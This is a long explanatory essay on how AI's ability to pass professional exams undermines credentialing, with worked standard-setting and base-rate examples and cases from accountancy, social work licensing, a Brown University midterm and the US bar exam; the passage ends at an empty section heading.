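# Certifying human competence when AI can pass the tests

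## What a professional exam is meant to prove

A professional credential is a formal statement by a third party that a person is competent at some kind of work. It exists to help people who do not know the holder. A patient has no good way to judge a surgeon, and a company has no easy way to judge someone it pays to attack its network and report the weaknesses, so both rely on an organisation that has already examined the person. Most credentials are either licences or certifications. A licence is legal permission to do work that the law forbids to anyone without one. A certification is usually voluntary and comes from a professional or commercial body. An American doctor needs a licence from a state medical board to treat anyone, and may then sit a specialty board's exam to become, for example, a board-certified plastic surgeon.

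The boundary between mandatory licensure and voluntary certification is less firm than the definitions suggest. Raymond, writing on the content of credentialing exams, notes that state law often requires schoolteachers to be certified, and that some states require radiologic technologists to pass a nominally voluntary test before licensing them. Buckendahl adds that an employer who hires only certified people in effect makes certification mandatory.

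Between the 1200s and the 1400s, European guilds set rules of entry largely to control trade (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025, *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*). Licensing is now justified as a way to protect the public, because an incompetent practitioner can do lasting harm before a client notices. Margolis and colleagues cite estimates that the United States licenses more than 1,100 occupations, covering about 30% of its workers. Critics argue that licensing still serves to control trade, and courts sometimes agree. A court in Utah upheld a hair braider's right to work without a cosmetology licence, because braiding lay outside the licensing board's task of protecting the public.

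AI systems can now pass many of the exams required for these credentials. If a candidate can consult one during the exam, a pass may reflect the software's ability rather than the candidate's. This is also a problem for AI safety, because rules for AI developers rely on people who test models for dangerous capabilities, audit safety claims or attack systems with permission, and someone has to establish that those people are good at it. How much AI undermines a credential depends on how the credential is designed.

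### From the job to the pass mark

Developing a professional exam starts with a job analysis, a study of what people in the occupation do and what they must know to do it safely. In a widely used method called the task inventory, a group of experts lists the job's tasks, and a large sample of practitioners rates each one, for instance by importance and frequency. The method is quick, but a list of separate tasks leaves out much of the reasoning that connects them. Another method starts with the problems practitioners have to solve and arranges them in a grid. For medicine, the rows might be settings (ward, emergency department, clinic) and the columns competencies such as medical knowledge and communication. The exam's developers then select what a test can feasibly measure and give the most weight to tasks that affect public safety. Margolis and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis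 about every seven to ten years.

Somebody then has to decide how many right answers are enough to pass. Most licensing and certification bodies use some form of the Angoff method, which relies on a panel of experts. At the American Board of Radiology, the panellists are volunteers who already hold the board's certificate, according to Babcock's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams*. The panel first pictures a borderline candidate, whom Assessment Strategies Inc.'s *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (2014) defines as a person with the minimum knowledge and skill needed to perform at the level of the licence. Each panellist then estimates, for each question, what percentage of borderline candidates would answer correctly. The table gives invented estimates for a five-question exam for electricians.

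| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the protective earth wire by its colour | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Put the steps for isolating a circuit in a safe order | 85 | 90 | 80 |
| Decide whether a planned bathroom socket meets the wiring rules | 70 | 75 | 65 |
| Choose a cable size for a given load and length | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Find the fault behind a set of meter readings | 40 | 55 | 35 |
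| Total, in marks | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.20 |

Each judge's percentages, written as fractions of a mark, add up to that judge's pass mark. The mean of the three totals, 3.5 marks out of 5, is the pass mark for the exam, so a candidate needs four right answers. Ricker uses the standard deviation of the judges' totals, here 0.3 of a mark, as the standard error of the pass mark, so closer agreement among the judges means less uncertainty about where the pass mark should be.

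The estimates are hard to make well. Judges who qualified long ago tend to forget how little a newcomer knows and expect too much of the borderline candidate. They may also expect too little because they underestimate how hard people drill for the exam. Many bodies therefore show the panel what share of candidates would fail under its first estimates and let it revise them, and a governing board often makes the final choice. Margolis and colleagues concede that statistics can't determine how much competence is enough, so the pass mark is a considered judgement by people who know the work.

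Proctoring (supervision in a test centre, or through a camera and software) is meant to ensure that the candidate works alone and uses only permitted materials. Most licences and many certifications require renewal through further training, a new test or, in some medical specialties, a continuing series of questions that doctors answer at home.

### The standard for certifiers

Anyone can set up a certification, and competing certifiers have a commercial reason to be lenient. The usual check is accreditation, which is formal recognition that a certifier is competent to certify others. Accreditors assess bodies that certify people against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17024. Its third edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), is dated March 2026 and replaced the 2012 edition. IAS (2026), an accreditation body, stopped taking applications under the old edition on 1 September 2026.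 Certifiers it has already accredited have until 27 March 2029 to show that they meet the new one, so some valid accreditations will rest on the 2012 rules until then. IAS will suspend any certifier that misses the date, and cancel its accreditation if the suspension is not lifted within six months.

The public draft of the new edition of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025) follows the same sequence as the electricians' exam. A certifier must base its scheme on a job analysis that identifies the tasks and the competence each one needs, and must keep that analysis up to date. It must confirm each candidate's identity, keep unauthorised aids out of the exam and check the results for signs of cheating. Supervision must be in real time unless the certifier can show that it meets these aims another way. No one who trained or examined a candidate may decide whether to certify them. In setting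 the renewal interval, the certifier must consider changes in technology and the harm an incompetent person could do. A holder's own declaration of continued competence is not enough for renewal.

The new edition also has a clause on AI, 6.5, which covers its use by certifiers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) lists the conditions in the final draft: a certifier that uses AI, for example to watch candidates, must validate the results, keep a human in charge and disclose the use to candidates who interact with it. Candidates' own use of AI comes under the general rule on unauthorised aids, and each certifier decides what to authorise in its own scheme. ISO/IEC's definition of competence, the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results", does not settle whether candidates should be allowed to use AI, because it could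 describe a person working alone or with an AI system.

### Kane's chain of inferences

Even a scrupulous certifier has only a candidate's answers as evidence, and drawing a conclusion about the person's work from them requires a large inference. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test score. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), the American measurement theorist Michael Kane complained that the literature on validity explained how to collect various kinds of evidence but gave much less help in deciding which kinds a particular test needed. His remedy was to tie the evidence to the details of how the score is interpreted. In practice, a tester writes out every step between the answers and the decision, then asks what would have to be true for each step to hold.

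Margolis and colleagues apply the later form of this account, which has four steps, to professional exams. For the electrician they run as follows:

- **Scoring** leads from the answers to a score. It holds if the marking is right, the conditions were the same for everyone and no candidate knew the questions in advance.
- **Generalisation** leads from the score on these questions to the score the candidate would get on all the questions the exam could have contained. A long exam that covers the whole field supports this step; five questions do not.
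- **Extrapolation** leads from ability on exam questions to performance in real buildings.
- **Interpretation and use** leads from that expected performance to a decision, in this case to grant the licence.

The conclusion is only as strong as the weakest step. Exam bodies usually have good evidence for scoring and generalisation, which depend on procedures they control. Extrapolation from exam results to performance in practice is much harder to test. For licences, the ideal test would compare the work of people who passed with that of people who failed, but this is impossible because people who fail cannot practise.

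Where certification is voluntary, certified practitioners can be compared with uncertified ones, and most of the evidence comes from American medicine. Among the studies Margolis and colleagues collect, one found that board-certified internists were five times less likely than uncertified ones to face disciplinary action. In another, heart attack patients had 19% lower mortality when their internist or cardiologist was certified. Internists who scored in the top quarter on the exam had 17% higher odds of following diabetes care guidelines than those in the bottom quarter. In Quebec, scores on licensing and certification exams were still related to the quality of primary care four to seven years later.

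These are correlations, and doctors who seek certification may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to the exam. Two of the chapter's three authors work for organisations that run medical exams, and one of them, Lipner, led the study behind the disciplinary figure. Kane gives such correlations little weight because any measure of good practice, such as a disciplinary record, needs its own validity argument. Still, the results are consistent across several specialties and outcomes. It is reasonable to believe that doctors who score higher tend to give somewhat better care.

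### Three ways AI breaks the chain

An exam most plainly fails to prove competence when a candidate gets the answers from an AI system, because the marks no longer record the candidate's own performance. Reference books and search engines had already raised a milder version of this problem. Margolis and colleagues observe that if a layperson could pass a licensing exam by looking up answers with unlimited time, nobody's result would mean anything. Open-book exams therefore have time limits, which work because searching takes time. An AI system can answer in seconds, so the limit is much less effective. The pass mark also becomes less meaningful, because all fifteen estimates in the electricians' table are for a person working unaided. A borderline candidate with a good AI system might get the fault-finding question right nearly every time, whereas the judges expected fewer than half of borderline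 candidates to do so.

Proctoring addresses this, though certifiers have been under pressure to do less of it. Margolis and colleagues report that unsupervised tests taken at home are becoming the norm for keeping a certification current.

Even if every candidate works alone and honestly, the score reflects unaided skill, which is what a person can do without AI. The client may instead receive assisted performance, which is what the person and an AI system achieve together. Someone with a mediocre score may do excellent work with a good system, and someone with a high score may accept its mistakes. In either case extrapolation fails, because the score no longer predicts performance at work as it once did. Better supervision of the exam would not fix this. The medical studies cannot show how large the problem is, because they date from 2002 to 2021, before AI chatbots came into general use.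 The relation they found between scores and care would have to be measured again among doctors who work with AI.

AI may also take over a task so completely that the job no longer needs the tested skill. Exam bodies have met this problem with earlier software. The American architects' registration board once had candidates solve design exercises in a simplified drawing program. It dropped the exercises partly because responsibility for that work had shifted within the profession and the program no longer resembled what architects used. A job analysis every seven to ten years can catch such changes, but AI systems change much faster.

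If the survey asks practitioners only how often they do a task by hand, a task that software now performs will drop out of the exam. But someone may still have to notice when the software gets it wrong, and that could require the old skill. A survey that asked how much harm would result if nobody could do the task might keep it in the exam.

A certifier that bans AI from the exam can be more confident about who produced the answers, but the exam becomes less like jobs in which people use AI every day. If the certifier allows AI to make the exam more realistic, it has to work out how much of the score is due to the candidate.

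### What a pass is worth, in numbers

Dishonest use of AI can quickly make a credential meaningless. To see how, first consider 1,000 candidates who take an exam without AI, of whom 700 are competent. If 90% of the competent candidates and 15% of the others pass, the credential goes to 630 competent people and 45 incompetent ones. A person who holds it is then 93% likely to be competent, compared with 70% for a candidate picked at random.

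Now suppose some of the incompetent candidates use an AI system that passes 98% of the time, while the competent ones still work alone.

| Share of incompetent candidates who use AI | Competent passers | Incompetent passers | Overall pass rate | Chance that a passer is competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 630 | 45 | 68% | 93% |
| 30% | 630 | 120 | 75% | 84% |
| All | 630 | 294 | 92% | 68% |

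If 30% of the incompetent candidates cheat with AI, the chance that someone who passes is competent falls to 84%. If all of them cheat, it falls to 68%, which is lower than the 70% that held before anyone sat the exam. The chance falls because it depends on the ratio between the two groups' pass rates. Without cheating, a competent candidate is six times as likely to pass as an incompetent one. With 30% cheating, the ratio drops to about 2.3, and when every incompetent candidate cheats it drops below one, because the AI passes more often than competent people do. A pass is then slight evidence of incompetence, and 70 of the 76 candidates who fail are competent. The exam loses all its value when about 90% of the incompetent candidates cheat, or when everyone uses the same AI system, because both groups then pass at about the same rate.

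The figures are invented, and real candidates do not divide neatly into competent and incompetent. The example still allows a comparison with resits, a weakness that exam bodies have long accepted. Margolis and colleagues note that resits raise the share of false passes. If failing candidates in the example could try three times without AI, and each attempt were independent, 86% of those who passed would be competent, close to the figure for 30% cheating. Modest cheating therefore does about as much harm as certifiers already tolerate. Widespread cheating is much worse, and an exam board might not recognise it at first, because a rise in the pass rate from 68% to 75% could equally come from a stronger group of candidates.

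### When the AI is the candidate

AI companies and researchers also give professional exams to AI systems. Concluding from a pass on the bar exam that a system could work as a lawyer requires the same four steps, and extrapolation is again the weak step.

An exam samples a small part of the job, and for people the sample works because those who have the tested abilities usually have the others the job needs. Someone who can answer two hundred questions about wiring has usually spent a long time around wiring, and has probably also learned to handle the tools, to ask the customer what happened before the lights went out and to stop when something looks wrong. The written exam measures none of these skills. Margolis and colleagues acknowledge that exams mostly leave out professionalism, communication and the ability to function within an organisation, but they argue from the medical studies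 that people who score high and practise poorly are the exception. That finding is about people, whereas an AI system learned to answer by training on enormous quantities of text, which may include revision guides and old exam questions. The abilities that accompany a high score in a person may be present in the machine, missing, or stronger than in any human, and an examiner cannot tell which from the score.

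Two features of credentials widen the gap. First, most professions also require education and a period of supervised experience, so the exam's designers could assume that candidates had completed both. Second, as Buckendahl notes, many exams let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. People who have had the same training seldom lack all ability in their weak areas, but an AI system could pass through excellent recall and still fail badly at some part of the work that every human candidate can manage.

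An AI system may still be able to do the job, and it may well do parts of it better than most licence holders. The evidence would have to come from trials on the work itself, as the evidence about doctors came from their patients' records. The AI system's pass does show that anyone with access to the same system can submit passing answers, whether or not they understand them.

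## Exams taken at home: accountancy, social work and a university course

Submitting an AI system's answers is easiest in an exam taken at home. Professional bodies began offering home exams during the Covid-19 pandemic, when lockdowns kept people away from test centres. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has about 258,000 members and 530,000 students worldwide, let candidates sit exams on their own computers while a proctor watched by webcam. ACCA kept these remote exams after the lockdowns, but announced in late 2025 that it would withdraw them almost everywhere.

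Despite ACCA's work to stop cheating, its chief executive, Helen Brand, thought that cheats were probably improving their methods faster than ACCA could improve its safeguards, according to the *Financial Times* and The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports that AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point". Before chatbots, regulators had already found cheating on internal tests at large audit firms.

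ACCA's *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams* sets out the new rules. On 4 November 2025 ACCA stopped selling remote places for its on-demand exams, and since March 2026 it has held its scheduled exams in centres. Candidates can still sit exams remotely in countries that have no centre, and they can take one qualification, a diploma in sustainability, remotely anywhere. Anyone who books a remote exam in one country and takes it in another loses the result. Candidates who bought remote places before the cut-off can use them until they expire.

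Pass rates hardly changed when remote candidates moved into centres, though they should have fallen if cheating had been widespread. The simple average across eleven papers was 47% in both March 2025 (OpenTuition, *ACCA pass rates*, 2025) and March 2026 (ACCA, 2026). The two June sessions also averaged 47%.

This is weak evidence that cheating was rare, because few candidates were remote. In its June 2025 results, ACCA (2025) counted 35,150 on-demand exams, of which 2,550, or 7%, were remote. If the share was the same for the scheduled papers, and one in five remote candidates passed only by cheating, about 3% of all passes would have been false. Moving everyone into centres would then have lowered the pass rate by only 1.4 percentage points, which is less than the change of up to four points in individual papers' pass rates between the two March sessions.

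Other British accountancy bodies have kept some online exams. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales still allows them for certain papers, although it has said reports of cheating are increasing. The Association of Taxation Technicians bans AI during online exams, requires a webcam and can disqualify offenders, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026). A ban makes it easier to punish candidates who are caught using AI, but it does not help proctors detect them.

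### How remote proctoring works and where it fails

At the start of a remotely proctored exam, the candidate usually holds an identity document up to the webcam, and a proctor or face-matching software compares the photograph with the candidate's face. The candidate then turns the camera around the room to show that the desk is clear and nobody else is present. During the exam, a secure browser blocks other programs and sends the screen, webcam video and sound to the proctoring company.

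One proctor may watch several candidates at once during the exam. Software flags unusual events, such as a second voice or a candidate who moves out of view or keeps looking away from the screen. The proctor can then question the candidate or stop the exam. Staff can review the recording before the certifier releases a result.

All these checks take place in a room, and on a computer, that the candidate controls. The simplest way round them is to use a second device. A webcam shows little beyond the candidate's face and shoulders, so the candidate can photograph each question with a phone propped beside the screen and read a chatbot's answer on it. One ACCA student told the *Financial Times* that a friend had put photographed exam questions into a chatbot. Proctors catch some candidates who use phones. PQ magazine's *You can't use your phone for exams!* describes a candidate of another accountancy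 body, CIMA, who repeatedly looked down at her phone during a remote exam.

Hidden software is harder to spot because the candidate can keep looking at the screen. A remote-access program lets someone elsewhere view and control the computer. The secure browser searches for such programs but can miss new or disguised ones. It may also have no program to find if a cable copies the video signal to another machine.

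One ACCA disciplinary case involved a combination of these methods. The committee found that during a remote exam in September 2024, a student had used a remote-access program called ToDesk or let somebody else use it. It also found that he or a third party had copied live exam questions into ChatGPT and shared them in a messaging app. In August 2025, eleven months after the exam, the committee removed him from the student register and ordered him to pay £7,951.50 in costs, according to ACCA's *Disciplinary Committee ordered student removed* (2025).

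ACCA had also alleged that a stand-in took all or part of the exam through the remote connection (full reasons for the decision, ACCA 2025). That allegation is not among those the committee found proved, but the method would defeat an ordinary identity check, which only establishes who is sitting in front of the camera. The right person can sit there while someone else answers the questions remotely.

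A test centre prevents most of these kinds of cheating because its staff provide the computer, can make candidates leave their phones outside and can see the whole room. But it still depends on honest staff. Another CIMA candidate offered an exam administrator money to let him use a phone during a washroom break, then offered more if the administrator would search for the answers. Glasses with a built-in camera and AI are a newer problem, since they can look like ordinary glasses.

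### What one detected attempt shows

On 23 March 2026 the Association of Social Work Boards (ASWB), which runs licensing exams for social workers in the United States, began a small trial of online proctoring. It was open to candidates who lived more than 100 miles from a test centre, and to some who needed special arrangements. A proctor caught one candidate trying to cheat and stopped the exam. ASWB invalidated the score, reported the candidate to the local licensing board and suspended the trial from 31 July, according to its *Online proctoring pilot suspended for Social Work Licensing Exams* (2026).

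The incident could equally suggest that the system worked, since the proctor noticed. To estimate how much cheating went unnoticed, ASWB would need to know what share of attempts its proctors detect. One detection suggests about two attempts if they detect half, and about twenty if they detect one in twenty. Chance widens the range further, because even if ASWB knew that its proctors detect exactly one attempt in ten, a single detection would be statistically compatible, at the 95% level, with anything from one attempt to 53.

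The announcement also doesn't say how many people sat the exam remotely, so we couldn't calculate a rate of cheating attempts even if we knew how many there were. Proctors are more likely to catch clumsy cheats than skilful ones, so the attempts they detect are poor evidence of the methods they miss.

A certifier could measure its detection rate by paying people to cheat. If twenty hired candidates tried a range of methods and proctors caught four, the certifier would have a rough detection rate of 20% and a list of the methods that worked. The rate would apply only to methods the hired candidates knew, but it would be much more informative than a count of real candidates caught cheating.

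ASWB's decision is still defensible as a precaution. A remote candidate who secretly records the questions can pass them on to many others, so one cheat may affect more than one result. But the detected attempt is not evidence that remote candidates cheat more than those in test centres. ASWB mentions past cheating incidents in the same announcement, and it did not close its centres because of them.

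### The midterm at Brown University

Another way to find out how much cheating goes undetected is to test the same people again under supervision. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, did this in the spring of 2026 in an advanced undergraduate course in mathematical economics. Serrano had always held the course's exams in a classroom. But in December 2025 an attacker shot and killed two students at the university and wounded nine other people. Many students were afraid to return to classrooms, so Serrano let them take the March midterm at home. The exam was closed-book and the students signed an integrity pledge, but nobody supervised them.

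The average mark was 96 out of 100, whereas in earlier years it had ranged from the 60s to the 80s. Forty of the 86 students had a perfect score, even though Serrano had made the exam harder than usual. When the graders gave the questions to ChatGPT, it answered one with a convoluted argument by contradiction, although a short direct proof was available. Dozens of students had used the same argument, according to *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026). Some students may also have helped each other. Serrano said in The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026) that students who often studied together had handed in identical answers and lost marks on the same questions.

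Serrano told the class what the graders had found and moved the final exam into a classroom. Both exams would count if their marks had roughly the same distribution; otherwise only the final would. Eighteen students then dropped the course and nine more skipped the final, according to Tom's Hardware. The 59 who remained averaged 48.6, the lowest final average in the course's history, and 19 of them failed. Only two students came within 10% of their midterm mark. Serrano voided the midterm. Svrluga (2026) reports in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight* that the best student had scored 95 on both exams.

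The 47-point gap between the two averages does not measure the effect of cheating alone. The final was a different exam, and the class was about three times its usual size. Serrano wonders whether the promise of take-home exams in the syllabus attracted the extra students, who may have been less prepared than earlier classes. Some may also have learned less because AI did their homework. Serrano's colleague Bobby Pakzad-Hurson has seen students with perfect homework do poorly on tests. Another colleague, Sylvia Kuo, saw exam scores fall over the past year in a course whose exams had stayed roughly the same for more than a decade. If Serrano's students also learned less, the low final average partly reflects gaps in knowledge that did not show on the midterm.

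The pattern of departures is harder to explain without cheating. Of the 40 students with perfect midterms, 22 (55%) left before the final, compared with five (11%) of the other 46. Students who had earned full marks honestly had the least to fear from another exam. The departures probably also raised the final average, if those who left would have done worse than those who stayed. Together with the shared proof, this pattern makes widespread cheating by far the most likely explanation, though it can't establish how many of the 86 students cheated.

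Serrano has since given up take-home exams for good and will no longer count homework towards the grade. Princeton University has required proctors at all its exams since July 2026, ending a 133-year tradition of unsupervised exams.

### Why detection accuses honest people

Serrano voided the midterm for everyone and so did not have to decide which students had cheated. Professional bodies usually have to decide whether a named person cheated, and some of the people their systems flag will be honest. How many depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all candidates who cheat.

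A survey of students at American research universities, which Kapoor describes for the University of California, gives a rough indication of how common cheating with AI is. About two-thirds of the students said they used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users, or about 6% of all respondents, admitted cheating with it. The true figure may be higher because people under-report their own cheating, but fewer people may be tempted to cheat in an exam under a camera than in coursework.

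Suppose a proctoring system flags 80% of cheats and 5% of honest candidates. Both figures are invented. The table shows the results for 1,000 candidates at three rates of cheating.

| Share of candidates who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest candidates flagged | Chance that a flagged candidate cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 6% | 48 | 47 | 51% |
| 30% | 240 | 35 | 87% |

If 6% of candidates cheat, nearly half of those flagged are honest. The system wrongly flags one honest person in twenty, which in a group of 1,000 means about 47 of the 940 honest candidates, and there are only 60 cheats to find. If 1% cheat, most of the flagged candidates are honest. The same flag from the same software therefore deserves much more weight in a class like Serrano's than in an exam where cheating is rare.

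Making the software less sensitive would reduce false accusations, but it would also let more cheats through. Certifiers can instead have a person review each flag, which helps when the explanation is obvious, such as a child walking into the room. It helps less when the reviewer has only the footage that the software wrongly flagged, because a candidate who looks away from the screen to think, or whose disability causes unusual movements, may look suspicious to a person too.

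A student wrongly found guilty of cheating can face heavy penalties. PQ magazine's *More ACCA students caught taking pictures of exam papers* lists four cases in which ACCA removed the student from its register and ordered them to pay costs of between £5,600 and £8,500. Those cases rested on specific findings about photographs and devices. Accusations based on suspicion alone can be badly wrong. In 2023, a professor at a Texas A&M university accused an entire class of using ChatGPT on its final assignments. Fortune (2023) reported that most of the students were later cleared.

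### What candidates lose when remote exams end

Ending remote exams also creates problems, mostly for people who never cheated. One ACCA student faced a 280-mile round trip for every exam. Others pointed out that Northern Ireland had only one centre and that Devon and Cornwall had none, according to PQ magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!* (2025). A long journey may also mean paying for a hotel and losing a day's pay, and it may prevent candidates who are ill or have caring duties from taking the exam.

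Disabled candidates may have reasons to prefer their own room and equipment. ACCA's published rules offer them additional support inside its centres and do not list disability as a ground for sitting remotely. Kingsley Napley, however, gives medical need as an exception. *ACCA and the End of Remote Exams* (2026), by VICTVS, does too, and says that ACCA will review such requests strictly case by case. VICTVS has a commercial interest because it sells exam services, but it reasonably asks whether people overestimate the risk of remote exams, since little is known about detection rates.

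Centres cost money too, and Kingsley Napley asks whether certifiers can afford them in the long run. So far the change has not reduced ACCA's total entries, which rose from 90,707 in March 2025 to 92,224 in March 2026, and from 111,639 in June 2025 to 119,662 in June 2026 (ACCA, 2026). But growth in the student body could easily hide the loss of a few thousand people who gave up because they couldn't reach a centre, so these totals are weak evidence of how the candidates who most needed remote exams have fared.

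The case for remote exams is strongest when the alternative is no exam at all, and ACCA accepts that argument for countries without a centre. Elsewhere, a certifier can make it easier to attend in person, for instance by hiring a supervised room in a remote region for a day or contributing to travel costs. ASWB's trial was limited to people who lived far from a centre or needed special arrangements, so these measures might have helped many of the same candidates. They would not help someone who can't leave home. For that person, the certifier needs either a home exam it can trust or a second check on the result.

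### Oral exams as a second check

Some universities have returned to oral exams. Emily Hammer, who teaches Middle Eastern languages and cultures at the University of Pennsylvania, pairs written papers with a conversation about them. Hammer forbids AI in the papers but tells students that the ban is impossible to enforce. In WHYY's *Perfect homework, blank stares*, Hammer says that anyone who didn't write their own paper will probably find defending it in person "a very stressful situation". Hammer's stated aim is to stop students losing skills, and deterring cheating is a side effect.

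An oral exam works as a check because the examiner can ask follow-up questions. An accountancy examiner might choose one of the candidate's written answers, ask why it treats a lease as a debt, then change a term of the lease and ask how that affects the answer. A candidate who worked out the original answer can usually say something sensible about the new case, but one who copied it has to work through the reasoning for the first time during the exam.

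The check could also clear many of the honest candidates in the table. Suppose that the 95 people flagged at a base rate of 6% all take an oral exam, which 90% of the cheats and 10% of the honest candidates fail. About 43 cheats and five honest people would then fail, so cheats would make up 90% of those who fail both checks, compared with 51% of those flagged. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. An anxious candidate who fidgets on camera may also freeze in conversation, in which case the oral exam would clear fewer honest people than calculated here.

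At twenty minutes each, examining everyone this way would take 29 hours for Serrano's 86 students and about 35,000 hours for the 103,785 exams completed in ACCA's March 2026 session, even with only one examiner per candidate. A large certifier could more realistically examine the people it has flagged and a small random sample of everyone else. If many people in the sample had passed but could not explain their answers, the certifier would learn that cheating was going undetected, which ASWB could not learn from its single case.

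Oral exams are less consistent than written ones. Examiners ask different questions and may disagree about the same answer. A twenty-minute conversation covers only a small part of the field, which weakens the step in Kane's argument from the questions asked to all those the exam could have contained. The examiner also sees and hears the candidate, so accent, appearance or a stammer can affect the mark. Fixed opening questions and two examiners who mark separately would reduce these problems, though a second examiner doubles the cost. A recording would give a failed candidate evidence for an appeal.

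An AI system that can hold a spoken conversation could question candidates for much less money and ask everyone the same opening questions. Before relying on its marks, a certifier would have to compare them with those of experienced human examiners. It would have to do this separately for groups such as second-language speakers and people with speech impairments, because good agreement on average can hide poor agreement for a minority. Candidates who take the oral exam at home would still need supervision, because a second AI system can listen to the questions and display answers on a phone or a pair of glasses. For ACCA's candidates in countries without a centre, a dependable oral check would probably require a trusted person in the room.

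## Law: the bar exam and supervised practice

Most American law graduates take the bar exam, their licensing exam, in a supervised hall, where copying from a chatbot is harder than it was in ACCA's home exams. But even under supervision, an exam that software can pass may not identify people who are ready to advise clients. The highest court in each state or territory decides who may practise there, and nearly all of these courts use questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a not-for-profit organisation. In 2026 ten jurisdictions switched to a new NCBE exam, and Oregon also lets graduates qualify without an exam.

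### GPT-4 and the Uniform Bar Exam

The older exam, the Uniform Bar Exam, takes 12 hours over two days and has a maximum score of 400 points. The 200 multiple-choice questions are worth 200 points in total, the six essays 120, and the two performance tests 80. In each performance test, candidates receive a file of documents and draft something a junior lawyer might write, such as a memo.

*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on all three parts of the bar exam, using an official practice paper for the multiple-choice questions and the July 2022 questions for the rest. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 68% for the average human candidate and 49.2% for an early version of ChatGPT. It averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays and performance tests. Its total score was about 297 points, while 266 was enough to pass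 in New York and 270 was enough in most states that used the exam.

The researchers helped GPT-4 by giving it the parts of each essay question one at a time and lightly rewording them. Its knowledge was uneven: it scored 88% on contracts but 65% on torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), where the average candidate scored 71%. The exam sets no minimum for any part, so strength in contracts made up for weakness in torts, as it would for a human candidate.

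OpenAI said that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Eric Martínez challenged this in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2023). The figure came from a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 would rank below the 69th percentile among July candidates and at about the 62nd among first-time takers. Among those who passed, it would rank at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

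This correction changes how GPT-4 compares with lawyers, but 297 points is still a passing score. Later models have done better on similar material. In 2025, law professors at the University of Maryland gave OpenAI's o3 model grades from B to A+ on eight of their final exams. Since the leading systems of 2026 are much stronger than either model, a bar examiner should assume that a candidate with access to one could pass any written part of the exam.

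### The NextGen bar exam

NCBE spent eight years developing the replacement, the NextGen Uniform Bar Exam. The first sitting was in July 2026, and 52 jurisdictions plan to use the exam by July 2028, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). The exam takes nine hours, split into three sessions over a day and a half. Each session combines multiple-choice questions, essays and performance tasks.

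The exam covers eight areas of law and seven skills. NCBE (2026) lists the skills as legal research, legal writing, issue spotting and analysis, investigation and evaluation, client counselling, negotiation and dispute resolution, and managing the client relationship. NCBE chose them through a national job analysis of lawyers in their first three years of practice. In a set of questions, the candidate might read a client's email and a draft lease, identify which missing fact matters most, and then write a letter of advice.

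Candidates work on their own laptops in a supervised room. They log in to the venue's Wi-Fi with a room-specific password, and each three-hour session then streams to the laptop in encrypted form. Under NCBE's plan, described in ABA Journal's *Washington calls off bar exam after NextGen UBE has tech issues*, proctors hired by the jurisdiction keep the exam secure and proctors hired by NCBE deal with technical problems.

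This arrangement prevents many of the methods that worked against home exams, but the candidate still controls the laptop before the exam. A hidden remote-access program like the one in the ACCA case could in principle run on the laptop, so the exam's security depends partly on NCBE's secure browser and on what the venue's network allows.

Candidates receive a single score between 500 and 750, with no separate marks for each section, according to The Bar Examiner, NCBE's magazine. Each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark, and NCBE recommends one between 610 and 620. Kara Smith, NCBE's chief product officer, describes three sources of evidence for that range:

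- expert judgements about the standard a new lawyer should meet
- a statistical comparison with scores on the old exam
- the calibration of the score scale in a full-length trial in October 2024

For the trial, NCBE selected about 2,000 people from more than 10,000 applicants so that the group would resemble the national pool of candidates (Gundersen, 2024, *A Busy Fall of NextGen Development*).

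Comparing the new exam with the old one keeps the standard from changing suddenly but also carries over any faults in the old pass marks. Pass marks already differed between states, so a candidate with 268 points could pass in New York but fail in most of the country.

Two graders mark each written answer independently and then resolve their differences, so grading depends less on any one person's judgement. Graders marked more than 64,000 answers this way after a January 2026 rehearsal with over 1,500 participants. In July, 2,640 people completed the exam, and Washington State released its results on 9 October.

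### Does testing skills make the exam harder for AI?

The new exam relies less on memorised rules, which should strengthen the step in Kane's validity argument from exam performance to performance in practice. The legal scholar Marsha Griggs (2025), in *Bar Examination*, criticises the old exams as speeded tests of memory and cites research in which practising lawyers could not pass the multiple-choice part. If competent lawyers forget much of what that part tests, it is a poor measure of what they need at work.

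The new bar exam is unlikely to be much harder for AI. Every task still gives the candidate text to read and asks for a choice or some writing. The old exam's performance tests were the most similar to the new tasks, and GPT-4 averaged well above half marks on the written parts of that exam in 2023. Performance tasks may suit an AI system, because the candidate receives the relevant documents and has less need to recall rules. AI systems sometimes invent court cases when working from memory, but they should be less likely to do so when given the real ones.

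Live tests of negotiation and counselling could be harder for AI than written ones. A real client may leave out an embarrassing fact or become angry, and the lawyer has to respond at once. On a written exam, the candidate reads about the client and describes or chooses what to do. This usefully tests whether someone knows what good counselling involves, but a person could answer well and still counsel badly.

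The exam has therefore become more relevant to legal work, but AI can still answer it about as easily as before. The ban on AI also departs further from practice than it used to, because NextGen tests research and drafting, and many lawyers now use AI for both.

### The failures of July 2026

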